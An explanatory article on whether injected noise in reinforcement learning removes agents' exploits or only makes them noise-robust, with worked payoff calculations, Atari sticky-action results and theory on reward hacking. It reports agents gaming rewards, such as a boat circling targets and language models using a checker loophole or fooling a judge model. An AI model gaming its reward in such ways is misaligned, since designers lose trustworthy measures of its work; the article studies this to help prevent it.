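# Does injected noise remove an agent's exploits or only make them robust to noise?

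## Exploits, injected noise and the outcomes to tell apart

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Such programs often find bugs or loopholes that score well but that their designers never meant them to use. One proposed defence is to inject noise by randomly disturbing the program's controls, or what it perceives, so that tricks that depend on precision stop working reliably. The noise may remove the incentive to use a trick, or it may only lead the program to learn a version that works despite the noise. The outcome depends on the trick, the type of noise and when the designers add it.

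### Agents, rewards and policies

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is a complete description of the environment at that moment, and the agent receives an observation, which may leave out parts of the state. The agent then picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training consists of changing the network's internal numbers.

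Much of the research on noise uses Atari 2600 games, run through a test platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an action as a joystick direction with an optional button press. The reward is typically the change in score since the last step. The agent usually observes the screen image, while the true state is stored in the console's 1,024 bits of memory. One frame lasts a sixtieth of a second.

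A run from start to finish is an episode, and the rewards in it add up to its return. Chance can enter through the policy or through the environment, so one policy may earn different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims at the expected return, the average over every course that an episode could take, with each course weighted by its probability. In the notation of OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, with a sum in place of the integral:

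J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

Here π is the policy, τ is one possible course of an episode, P(τ | π) is the probability of that course under the policy, and R(τ) is its return. A policy that earns 100 points in three out of four episodes and 0 in the other has an expected return of 75. The formula has no term for what the designers intended, so training does not favor a policy that wins a boat race over one that drives in circles for the same expected return.

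Policies also differ in how much they depend on what the agent observes. An open-loop strategy is a fixed sequence of actions, carried out regardless of the state. A closed-loop strategy chooses each action from the current observation, and so can correct errors. Crossing a dark bedroom by counting steps is open-loop, while crossing it with the light on and walking round a chair that someone has moved is closed-loop. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. A memorised list of joystick movements could therefore score well, as Machado and colleagues point out. Many strategies mix the two. An agent might respond to the screen for most of a game but use a memorised sequence of inputs in the half second when a glitch is available.

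### Three kinds of exploit

An exploit is a strategy that earns reward by using mechanics or scoring rules in a way the designers did not intend. An intended strategy earns reward by doing what the designers wanted. The literature has two near-synonyms for exploiting. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use their title term for behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, prefer "reward hacking", meaning an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

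A strategy can be surprising without being an exploit. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, but its makers wanted it to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues put that move at one end of a spectrum and clear cases of gaming at the other. They concede that no objective test separates the two, so someone has to say what the task was for.

Dharna and colleagues divide exploits by where the flaw lies. Some come from a flawed reward, which designers must revise, and others from a glitch or omission in the environment, which designers must repair. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and environment together specify the task. To study the effect of noise, glitches must also be divided by how precisely the agent has to act to exploit them.

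Some bugs need exact timing. In a platform game, for example, pressing "jump" on the single frame when a door closes might put the character inside the wall, next to the exit. If the player presses it one frame early or late, the character bumps into the door. Machado and colleagues name the Atari game Q\*bert as one in which an agent can exploit bugs through a perfectly timed sequence of actions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an evolutionary algorithm that found a sequence of actions that completes Q\*bert's first level without moving the game on to the next. The platforms blink and the agent quickly gains points, which raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes the same bug and reports that 22 of 30 test runs of one trained network from different starting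 conditions ended with a low score. This is consistent with a trick that needs particular circumstances, but it does not show that timing was the circumstance.

Other errors in physics or simulation can be exploited over a range of conditions. Suppose a simulated delivery robot gets a free push forward whenever it leans its crate against a wall, at any shallow angle and at any speed. The push doesn't depend on what the robot does in any single frame. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a real example, in which a wall in a test level lacked its collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A scripted character followed its navigation map around the wall, while the learning agent soon walked straight through. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from simulated hide-and-seek. The agents could apply force to themselves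 whether or not they were touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter.

In a third group of exploits, the environment works as designed but the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. For example, a warehouse robot that earns a point each time a parcel crosses the loading line might carry one parcel back and forth all day. Dharna and colleagues retell the standard real case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course. The agent did time its turns to the targets' return, but a mistimed turn presumably loses only one hit, whereas a mistimed jump at the imaginary door loses everything.

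Real exploits can fall into more than one of these groups. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) documents a bug in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. If the character jumps from a rope in one particular room and touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game consumes the key and gives a reward. The reward comes from a glitch, and the agent can collect it indefinitely because a new key later appears elsewhere for it to fetch.

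### Kinds of injected noise

Control jitter is random disturbance of the agent's actions, or of their timing, before they reach the environment. Its best-known form is sticky actions. At each step the environment carries out

- the agent's new action, with probability 1 − s
- the previous action again, with probability s

where s is the stickiness. "Previous" means the action that the environment last executed, which need not be the one that the agent last requested. Delays can therefore chain. If the agent keeps asking for the same new action, the old one runs exactly k more times with probability sᵏ(1 − s). Machado and colleagues set s to 0.25. At that value the new action takes effect at once 75 percent of the time and one step late about 19 percent of the time, and it is two or more steps late in the remaining 6 percent. The average delay is a third of a step. *First return, then explore*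 (2020) likens the effect to a human player who presses a button slightly too early or too late, or holds it too long. Designers adopted sticky actions chiefly to stop agents from relying on memorised sequences.

Uniformly random actions are a cruder disturbance than sticky actions. With a small probability, the environment replaces the agent's choice with one drawn at random from all legal actions. Sticky actions only repeat the last action the environment executed, whereas a random action may be one that no sensible policy would choose at that point. In Q\*bert, the character hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off, so a single random action can make the agent lose a life.

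Under random delay, actions take effect after a variable lag. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) separates the delay before an observation reaches the agent from the delay before an action takes effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) adds the agent's computing time and notes that only the total matters for decisions. A late observation therefore hampers an agent in the same way as a late action, and counts here as control jitter. Delay and stickiness can look alike, but Machado and colleagues point to a practical difference. Under sticky actions, an agent whose character nears the edge of the pyramid can send "do nothing", and that command will probably take effect in time. Under random delay, the old command keeps running until the lag has passed.

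Observation noise disturbs what the agent perceives, for example by adding a random error to each sensor reading. It doesn't change the environment or the controls, so the character still jumps on the frame when the agent issues the jump command, but the agent is less able to tell which frame that is.

All these disturbances can follow one of two schedules. Steady noise is drawn afresh at every step from a distribution that stays the same in every episode, as with sticky actions when s is fixed at 0.25. Between-episode variation redraws some feature of the environment, or the noise level, at the start of each episode and then holds it fixed. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a set of robot-control tasks that allows both schedules and can vary features including gravity, wind, and the robot's mass and torso length. A mild form of between-episode variation for Atari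 starts each game with a random number of idle steps, after which the game is as predictable as before. *First return, then explore* observes that with only 30 possible starting states, memorisation becomes harder but remains possible.

Results under one kind of noise do not necessarily carry over to another. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) point out in *STORI* that an agent that copes with sticky actions may still fail under other kinds of randomness. Their point is about ordinary performance, but the same caution applies to exploits, since noise that disrupts a jump timed to a single frame may not stop an agent from using a gap where a wall is missing.

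### Noise in training and noise in testing

Designers can add noise during both learning and testing, which Gu and colleagues call "in-training", or during testing alone, which they call "post-training". They tried both on a simulated running robot, adding random errors to its observations or its actions. Performance fell as the errors grew, and it fell faster when the agent had learned without them.

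Machado and colleagues reproduce an older comparison of two versions of a game-playing program across 61 Atari games. The version trained without noise did much worse when several forms of mild noise were added. The version trained with some random disturbance scored lower than the first in the noiseless games but held up better in the noisy ones. Noise added only at evaluation can expose a fragile exploit but cannot remove it, because the policy is already fixed. Noise during training changes which policies score highest, so it can change which policy the agent learns.

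### Four outcomes and three measurements

Suppose that designers know of an exploit, train an agent with noise, and want to know what they have achieved. There are four possibilities:

- The exploit is removed: the trained agent no longer uses it, even when the noise is switched off.
- The exploit is suppressed: it disappears while the noise is on and returns when the noise stops.
- The exploit survives in a noise-robust form, a version that still pays while the noise is present.
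- The agent comes to use the noise itself, for instance by standing where a random shove will carry it over a barrier that its own controls could not clear.

The score cannot separate these cases, because a drop under noise may mean that an exploit has failed or only that the agent plays the intended game less well. Designers need the exploit rate, the share of episodes in which the agent profits from the exploit, and measuring it requires a way to detect the exploit. The detector in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* is a workable model. It flags a reward as an exploit if the reward arrives while two checks on the screen image hold, one of which confirms that the character is in the affected room. It also helps to count failed attempts, because an agent that keeps missing the one-frame jump is still attempting the exploit. The count needs many episodes. If the Q\*bert agent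 triggered its bug in 8 runs out of 30, an observer who watched three runs would have had about a two in five chance of not seeing the bug.

Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the exploit rate three times: with the noise on, with the noise off and the policy unchanged, and after further training without noise.

| Outcome | Noise on | Noise switched off | After further training without noise |
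|---|---|---|---|
| Removed exploit | Low | Low | Low, or rising if the agent relearns it |
| Suppressed exploit | Low | High at once | High |
| Noise-robust exploit | High | Usually high | High, perhaps in the original, more precise form |
| Use of the noise | High | Falls | Low, unless the agent finds another exploit |

The measurement with the noise switched off is easy to skip, but it matters because a trained model can use an exploit under one condition and not under another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, under instructions that openly described a loophole in the checking program. They used the loophole in nearly every case. When the experimenters deleted the description at test time, the models almost stopped using the loophole, with no further training. A suppressed exploit follows the reverse pattern, since it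 is absent in training and returns afterwards. But the result still shows that the exploit rate under one condition can't be inferred from the rate under the other.

Further training without noise tests how long a removal lasts. The bug is still in the environment, and without noise it yields as much reward as before, so an agent that has stopped using the exploit may learn it again. The natural comparison is a new agent trained without noise from the start. If the new agent never discovers the exploit either, a low exploit rate in the noise-trained agent is no evidence that the noise removed anything. If the new agent discovers the exploit and the noise-trained agent relearns it just as quickly, the noise only delayed its use.

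## How noise changes what an exploit is worth

Control jitter changes what happens when the agent requests an action, but not how the result is scored. An exploit still earns reward when it works, but it may work less often, and the agent's incentive to use it depends on the size of that drop. For simple exploits, designers can estimate this with a short calculation.

### The same reward in a new environment

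Suppose that an agent in state x requests action a, and that the noise then determines which action b the environment executes. Let N(b | x, a) be the probability of each executed action, and let P(x′ | x, b) be the probability that the original environment moves from x to x′ after executing b. The agent controls only its request, so it faces these transitions:

P̃(x′ | x, a) = Σ_b N(b | x, a) · P(x′ | x, b)

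With injected noise, the transitions for a chosen action become the average of the original transitions over the actions that the environment may execute. For example, if a robot chooses left at a fork, and one choice in ten is replaced by a coin toss between left and right, the robot goes left 95 percent of the time and right 5 percent.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, derive this average for agents that sometimes swap their chosen action for one from a fixed alternative policy. They studied agents that try random actions to learn, but the algebra is the same when the environment makes the swap. They prove that a policy has exactly the same value in the averaged environment as in the original one with the noise mixed into its actions. Sticky actions fit the formula once the state includes the last executed action, with an alternative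 policy that repeats that action.

Noise doesn't change the points for reaching a place or hitting a target. If the reward depends on the action itself, as when a thruster burns fuel, the expected reward for a requested action also becomes an average, because the reward depends on the action that is actually executed. An agent that finds the best policy will keep exploiting exactly when, under noise, the exploit has a higher expected return than the intended strategy. This comparison uses the best version of the exploit under noise, which may differ from the one the agent used before.

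### A worked example

In a hypothetical platform game, a glitch gives 100 times the score of playing properly. To trigger it, the agent must change its input k times, each time on one exact frame. If it misses any of those frames, it gets nothing. A ratio of 100 is high but not absurd, since the Q\*bert bug raised the record score about fortyfold.

With stickiness s, each change of input takes effect on the right frame with probability 1 − s. Frames on which the agent holds the same input carry no risk, because repeating that input changes nothing. A sequence with k changes therefore works with probability (1 − s)ᵏ.

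At s = 0.25, a sequence with 10 changes works 5.6 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is about 5.6 times that of the intended strategy, so the best policy uses it. A sequence with 20 changes works 0.3 percent of the time, and its expected payoff is about a third of that of the intended strategy, so the agent does better with the intended strategy.

The exploit breaks even when 100(1 − s)ᵏ = 1. Solving for s gives the threshold

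s\* = 1 − (1/100)^(1/k)

which is about 0.37 for 10 changes and 0.21 for 20. For a different payoff ratio, replace the 100. At a stickiness of 0.25, an exploit that pays 100 times the intended return breaks even at 16 changes, and one that pays 1,000 times breaks even at 24. Each further factor of ten in the payoff makes up for only eight more exact inputs, so stickiness works well against long, precise sequences even when they pay a great deal.

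The calculation so far assumes that noise doesn't reduce the intended strategy's return. If that strategy keeps only a fraction g of its return, the exploit remains worthwhile when 100(1 − s)ᵏ > g. Machado and colleagues compared two learning algorithms' scores in five Atari games with and without a stickiness of 0.25. With stickiness, the scores of DQN, which uses a neural network, ranged from 11 percent lower to 2 percent higher. Those of Sarsa, an older method that uses hand-designed features, were 1 to 19 percent lower. These scores don't separate intended play from exploits, but they suggest that g is often close to 1. If the intended strategy lost 19 percent of its return, the 10-change exploit's advantage would rise only from 5.6 to about 7.

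The correction is much larger when the intended strategy needs precision too. If proper play takes 10 exact changes of input and the exploit takes 20, both returns share a factor of (1 − s)¹⁰, which cancels, and the exploit is again worth 5.6 times the intended strategy at s = 0.25. If proper play needs more exact inputs than the exploit, adding noise makes the exploit relatively more attractive.

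### Retries and fatal failures

The example allowed one attempt per episode. Many glitches allow more, because a character that bumps into the door can step back and jump again. If failed attempts carry no penalty, a sequence that works 5.6 percent of the time will work at least once in 50 tries about 94 percent of the time. The 20-change sequence, which wasn't worth trying once, becomes worthwhile with as few as four penalty-free attempts.

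The table assumes that the glitch pays once per episode, and gives payoffs as multiples of the intended strategy's return.

| Exact changes of input | Payoff at s = 0.25, one attempt | Threshold s\*, one attempt | Payoff at s = 0.25, up to 50 free attempts | Threshold s\*, up to 50 free attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 94 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 15 | 0.35 |
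| 40 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Failure may instead end the episode, for instance if the character falls off the level. The agent then risks losing whatever it could still have earned by playing properly. Suppose that an attempt ends the episode whether or not it succeeds. With 20 changes at s = 0.25, the attempt has an expected payoff of 0.32, which is less than the full intended return of 1 available at the start. The attempt becomes the better choice once less than 32 percent of that return remains, so the best policy plays properly for about two thirds of the reward and then tries the glitch. If the glitch is still available when nothing else remains to earn, any chance of success makes it worth trying.

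### Narrow peaks and broad ones

The same calculation works for continuous controls, such as a motor's force or an angle of release. Shani and colleagues consider the case where the executed action is the requested one plus Gaussian noise. The expected reward for a request is then a weighted average of the rewards for all actions around it, with the nearest counting most. The noise therefore smooths the curve of reward against action, flattening narrow peaks while barely changing broad plateaus.

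An agent operating a simulated catapult might earn a reward of 1 for any release angle within a 60-degree range. Far outside that range, a flaw in a wall lets the stone through and earns the agent 100, but only within a window 0.2 degrees wide, and angles on either side of it earn nothing. If noise in the release angle has a standard deviation of 1 degree, a shot aimed at the window hits it 8 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 8. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the expected reward falls to 0.8, while a shot aimed at the middle of the intended range still earns almost 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to use the exploit. A window ten times as wide tolerates ten times as much noise, so a 2-degree window would still give an expected reward of 8 with 10 degrees of noise.

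The reward around the peak also matters. If the window lay inside the intended range, the agent would usually still get a reward of 1 when it missed, so it would lose nothing by aiming for the window. No amount of smoothing would then make the agent prefer to aim elsewhere for safety.

Shani and colleagues prove that if noise sometimes replaces the agent's action with one from a fixed alternative policy, the best policy under that noise does at least as well when the replacements become rarer or stop. The result covers sticky actions if the agent knows which action the environment last executed. An agent that relies on a noise-robust exploit under sticky actions will therefore earn at least as much reward when the designers turn the stickiness off.

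They also show that Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the catapult is aimed at a wall with two narrow windows 2 degrees apart, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best aim is midway between the windows, because errors will carry some stones into each. Without the noise, every stone would hit the wall between them, so an agent that learns this aim is using the noise itself.

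Another of their theorems implies that moderate noise can't remove a lucrative exploit when single mistakes lose little reward. Let L be the largest loss of return that a single swapped action can cause, in any state, if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If swaps happen with probability s, the best achievable return falls by at most sL/(1 − γ). With s = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and L = 0.5, the loss is at most 5 points. If an exploit leads the intended strategy by more than 5 points, the agent must still have a reason to exploit, unless the noise makes intended play more rewarding.

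### Training against the worst action

Random noise spoils an exploit only by chance. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) replaces random noise with an adversary that tries to minimize the agent's return. In one version, the adversary overrides the agent with probability α at each step and picks the worst action. In the other, the environment always executes a weighted average of the two actions, with weight 1 − α on the agent's and α on the adversary's.

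Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover version always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, whereas the blended version may require the agent to randomise so that the adversary can't anticipate it. They give an algorithm for the takeover version that converges to the best worst-case return when it can calculate each step exactly. They also show that preparing for takeovers is equivalent to preparing for the worst environment in a particular set. Each environment mixes the original transitions and rewards with those that some other policy would produce, in the proportions 1 − α and α.

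An adversary can break exploits that stickiness doesn't. If a glitch requires the agent to hold one button for 10 frames, stickiness can't interrupt the hold once it has begun, but an adversary can interrupt it on any frame. With α = 0.1, the hold survives 35 percent of the time, so a glitch that yields 100 times the intended return would still yield 35 times that return on average. An exploit that one bad action can't spoil, such as walking through the wall with no collision mesh, loses far less of its value.

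These theorems show that the algorithm converges on the policy with the highest guaranteed score. The adversary attacks every source of score in the same way, so if an exploit has a higher worst-case return than the intended strategy, the algorithm will converge on the exploit. On most of the simulated robots, training against an adversary raised the return even in tests without disturbances. But Tessler and colleagues measured only the return, so their experiments don't show whether the robots earned it through exploits.

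### Paying the agent to act randomly

Maximum-entropy training produces a kind of robustness without any outside disturbance. It adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action in a given state, and ln n if it picks evenly among n actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this bonus protects a policy against certain changes in the reward and in the environment.

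Their theorem about rewards shows that maximising the return plus the bonus is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a set of similar reward functions, none of which falls too far below the training reward for any state or action. This covers modest scoring errors. But an exploit typically relies on a training reward that is far too high, such as 100 where the designers would have given nothing, and the theorem offers little protection against that.

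The theorem about environments covers a range of changes in the transitions that grows with the policy's entropy. To get the guarantee for a given reward, designers must train the agent on a pessimistic version, which combines the logarithm of that reward with a term for how random the transitions are. The logarithm would weaken many exploits, because it turns a ratio of 100 to 1 into a difference of only 4.6, but that protection comes from changing the reward. The theorem guarantees that the policy keeps getting reward when the environment changes, whether that reward comes from intended play or an exploit.

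Eysenbach and Levine also show by experiment that an entropy bonus differs from injected noise. An agent trained with the bonus had to cross a plane without entering penalized regions. It moved precisely near those regions and more randomly after passing them. When they added independent noise to the actions of an ordinary policy, it strayed into the penalized regions. The agent with the bonus chooses where to be precise, so it can also be precise during the half second when a glitch is available.

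As a rough calculation, suppose that an agent earns a bonus for each unit of entropy equal to a tenth of the intended strategy's return. Atari has 18 combinations of joystick and button, so an agent that fixes one action instead of choosing evenly loses at most ln 18, or about 2.9 units of entropy. Twenty exact inputs then reduce the bonus by at most 5.8 times the intended return, while the glitch gains 99 times that return. The exploit is still worthwhile under the bonus, but would not have been under a stickiness of 0.25. This is because the lost bonuses add up over the inputs, whereas stickiness multiplies the chance of success by a constant factor below one for each input.

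A preference for broad strategies can also lead an agent away from the best policy. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give an example in which the agent first chooses between two states. In the good state it picks a number from −1 to 1, and earns 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does. With the entropy bonus included, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad one about −0.3. A maximum-entropy algorithm learned to choose the bad state, while a standard algorithm chose the good one. Injected noise would have the same effect if it spoiled more than about 9.5 percent of the agent's attempts in the good state, because the expected return there would then fall below the −1 from the bad state. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any environment with continuous actions can be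 extended so that the bonus misleads the agent at a chosen state while the best policy stays the same.

### Noise and the theory of reward hacking

Theorists have mostly studied reward hacking without injected noise, but some of their results carry over. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, which captures what the designers want. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies, a pair avoids being hackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The theorem doesn't depend on the environment's transitions, so it still applies after noise has changed them. It also holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Noise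 may therefore remove a particular exploit, but it doesn't generally make a flawed reward safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability means only that hacking is possible, and an agent in training may never find policies that exploit the difference.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a matching result about transitions. The paper is about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, but its main theorem compares any two sets of transitions under the same reward. Unless the two sets rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same return, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the two sets are the original game and its noisy version, noise will almost always reverse some ranking, but the theorem doesn't determine whether the policy that drops is the exploit or skilled intended play.

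The paper also bounds how large a reversal can be. Let each step pay between 0 and 1, let H = 1/(1 − γ) be roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead, and let δ be the largest change that the noise makes to any transition probability. Rearranging the paper's formula gives the largest reversal that can occur:

ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

A reversal of size ε means that one policy leads by ε without noise and the other leads by ε with it. Stickiness changes transition probabilities by at most s. With H = 100 and s = 0.25, the bound on ε is 96 points out of a possible 100, so noise at the usual Atari level could in principle overturn almost any ranking. At s = 0.001, the bound is still 9 points. These are worst cases over all environments, and reversals in a typical game may be much smaller.

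Neither theorem gives a reason to expect noise to lower the value of exploits more than the value of intended play. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although they work with language models and don't inject noise. They assume that the true reward changes gradually, so two similar answers deserve similar scores. If the proxy gives two such answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A sharp peak in the proxy is therefore evidence of an error, and designers can't trust the scores of a policy that often produces answers around such peaks.

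Their remedy penalises steepness during training, which pushes the policy towards flatter regions. In one experiment, a small language model trained on school mathematics problems while another model judged its answers. Without the penalty, steepness rose just as the model began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse. Flatness and tolerance of noise are closely related. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon that policies at flatter reward peaks cope better with disturbed actions and observations.

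The argument depends on the true reward changing gradually. That is plausible for the wording of an answer, but less so for a platform game, where a jump one frame late can be a real failure. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't show whether their method keeps a policy out of regions that are flat but wrong. The missing collision mesh and the CoastRunners loop both still work when played imprecisely, so they are exploits of this kind.

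## Exploits that depend on exact timing

Noise hurts a strategy most when every input has to land on one exact frame. The clearest evidence comes from Atari games, where an algorithm that did little more than memorise inputs lost most of its score when researchers made the controls slightly unreliable.

### Why the games repeat themselves

Atari programmers tried to make their games unpredictable. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that many games produced "random" numbers by a fixed rule that turned each number into the next. The first number was always the same, so the programmers applied the rule once per frame, starting at the title screen. Human players waited slightly different amounts of time before starting, so each game began from a different number. A program can start on the same frame every time, which makes the random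 events repeat.

The Arcade Learning Environment removes the remaining variation. Resetting a console can leave different values in its timers and memory, but Machado and colleagues note that the platform contains code to guarantee a single starting state. An agent can therefore learn the result of a sequence of inputs by trying it once.

### How the Brute works

Some of the same researchers had written an algorithm, the Brute, to take advantage of this. It stores everything that has happened to it in a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the screen image and reward that followed. A point in the tree thus stands for a complete history of play up to that moment. The Brute repeats three steps:

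1. It plays an episode, mostly following the best route it has found so far, with an occasional random action in search of a better one.
2. It adds any new actions, images and rewards to the tree.
3. It works back from the end of the episode to the start, updating the value of each action it took.

Without noise, the value of action a after history h is

q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b)

where r is the reward that followed, h′ is the history extended by that step, and b ranges over the possible next actions. An action that the Brute has never tried counts as minus infinity. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, since the Brute has already earned that much by that route. Random actions become rarer at points that it has visited often, so it spends little time revising the opening of a good route.

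The Brute's tree includes the screen images, but without noise they add no information, because the same actions always produce the same images. The Brute therefore learns an open-loop strategy. It also can't generalise, because it treats two screens that differ by one pixel as parts of separate histories and can't apply what it learned from one to the other.

This is an exploit of the test platform, and it needn't involve a bug in any game. The Brute might shoot the aliens in Space Invaders just as the game's designers wanted, but it relies on the repeatability of a platform that is meant to test general competence. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

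### The sticky-action experiment

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa, on five games with stickiness set to either 0 or 0.25. Sarsa used hand-designed features that described the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. Every run lasted 50 million frames, and its score was the average over the last 100 episodes. The Brute and Sarsa each had 24 runs per condition, and DQN had five. Each algorithm learned at the same stickiness at which it was scored, so the Brute had the whole run to adapt to the noise.

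| Game | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 (−96%) | 4,173 → 3,411 (−18%) | 3,501 → 3,123 (−11%) |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 (−62%) | 2,098 → 1,851 (−12%) | 4,687 → 4,552 (−3%) |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 (−100%) | 32.1 → 31.8 (−1%) | 32.2 → 31.6 (−2%) |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 (−87%) | 1,340 → 1,204 (−10%) | 1,397 → 1,431 (+2%) |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 (−90%) | 723 → 583 (−19%) | 673 → 687 (+2%) |

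Without noise, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and about twice the learners' scores in Space Invaders. With noise, it came last in every game.

The Brute collapsed because of the structure of its tree. When an input takes effect a frame late, the screen usually changes, and the Brute reaches a history that it may never have seen. Every action in an unseen history has a value of minus infinity, so the Brute picks at random. A stored sequence with 20 changes of input plays out exactly only about once in 300 attempts, and an episode can last 18,000 frames.

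The learners' losses were much smaller, but Sarsa's were probably real. Judging by the spread between runs, four of its five losses are more than twice their standard error (a measure of how much an average varies by chance), and the fifth, in Beam Rider, is just under twice. None of DQN's changes reaches twice its standard error, but a modest loss could easily go undetected with five runs per condition. It is unclear from the scores whether Sarsa had been relying on determinism a little or the noise made the games harder.

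Machado and colleagues then tested both learners on 60 games with sticky actions. The learners performed worse than in earlier published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This comparison is looser, because the older results came from various test procedures.

### Why repeat the last action?

The researchers wanted noise that would break memorised sequences without making the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism. They also wanted to add it without changing the emulator, the program that imitates the console. They compared sticky actions with five alternatives, which differ in ways that matter for timing bugs.

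Two of the alternatives change only the starting point. The platform can make the agent idle for a random number of frames, or it can start the agent from one of several positions, such as positions from a human's game. Everything after that is deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the idle frames have no effect. Machado and colleagues warn that random starts don't stop an agent from exploiting a bug with a perfectly timed sequence, as in Q\*bert. The sequence still works every time the agent reaches the right state.

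The Q\*bert bug in *Back to Basics* supports this. The agents trained and played with up to 30 idle frames at the start of each game, and one of them still learned to trigger the bug. The trained network always chose its highest-rated action and the game was otherwise deterministic, so only the length of the initial wait can explain why the bug appeared in about 8 of the 30 test games and not in the others. Those games raised the agent's mean score to 263,242, while the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. With random starts, the bug was unreliable but still earned far more points than anything else the agents had learned.

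Uniformly random actions affect the whole episode, but they can ruin ordinary play. In Q\*bert, for example, they can make the character fall while it is only waiting at the edge of its pyramid. Suppose the noise replaces 5 percent of actions and 4 of the 18 possible actions lead over the edge. A character that waits there for one second, or 60 frames, will fall about half the time. Under sticky actions, waiting is safe once the character is standing still, because the action being repeated is "do nothing".

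Sticky actions also let the agent override an earlier command, whereas under a random delay the new command takes effect only after the delay. If the agent sends "do nothing" four frames before its character lands at the edge, the old command lasts through all four frames only 0.4 percent of the time at a stickiness of 0.25.

An agent can therefore tolerate stickiness where the game accepts inputs a few frames late, but a trick that requires an input on one exact frame leaves no room for delay. At the same stickiness, a sequence of 10 exact inputs works only 5.6 percent of the time. If each input can land one frame late without affecting the others, the sequence works 52 percent of the time. With two frames of tolerance, which gives each input a window of a twentieth of a second, it works 85 percent of the time.

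The remaining two alternatives also have weaknesses. With random frame skipping, each action lasts for a random number of frames, but a new action always takes effect immediately, so an agent could still trigger a one-frame glitch with a single input if it happened to be choosing an action on that frame. Running the game and the agent separately, with real communication delays between them, also discourages memorisation. But the delays vary between machines, which makes results hard to reproduce, and the game becomes deterministic again when communication is fast enough.

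*Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) introduced a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games. It adds a milder form of stickiness because deterministic environments often allow trivial scripted solutions. The agent chooses an action every four frames, and each action starts one frame late with a probability of 0.25. The delay never exceeds one frame, so it does not affect a trick that still works one frame late.

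### Sticky actions as the default

Since version 0.5.0 of the Arcade Learning Environment, sticky actions have been on by default, with a stickiness of 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human play-testers couldn't detect any delay. That is a sensible way to protect ordinary play, but it doesn't account for how precisely a bug must be timed. Stopping an agent from exploiting a bug with a two-frame window may require a higher value, and human players might then notice the lag.

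The default repeat probability also depends on which version of a game researchers load. The Farama Foundation lists it as 25 percent for v0 and v5, and zero for v4. A high score on v4 is therefore no evidence that an agent can cope with unreliable controls.

*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, also turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and of a stronger successor, Rainbow, although Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow outperformed DQN with or without this noise.

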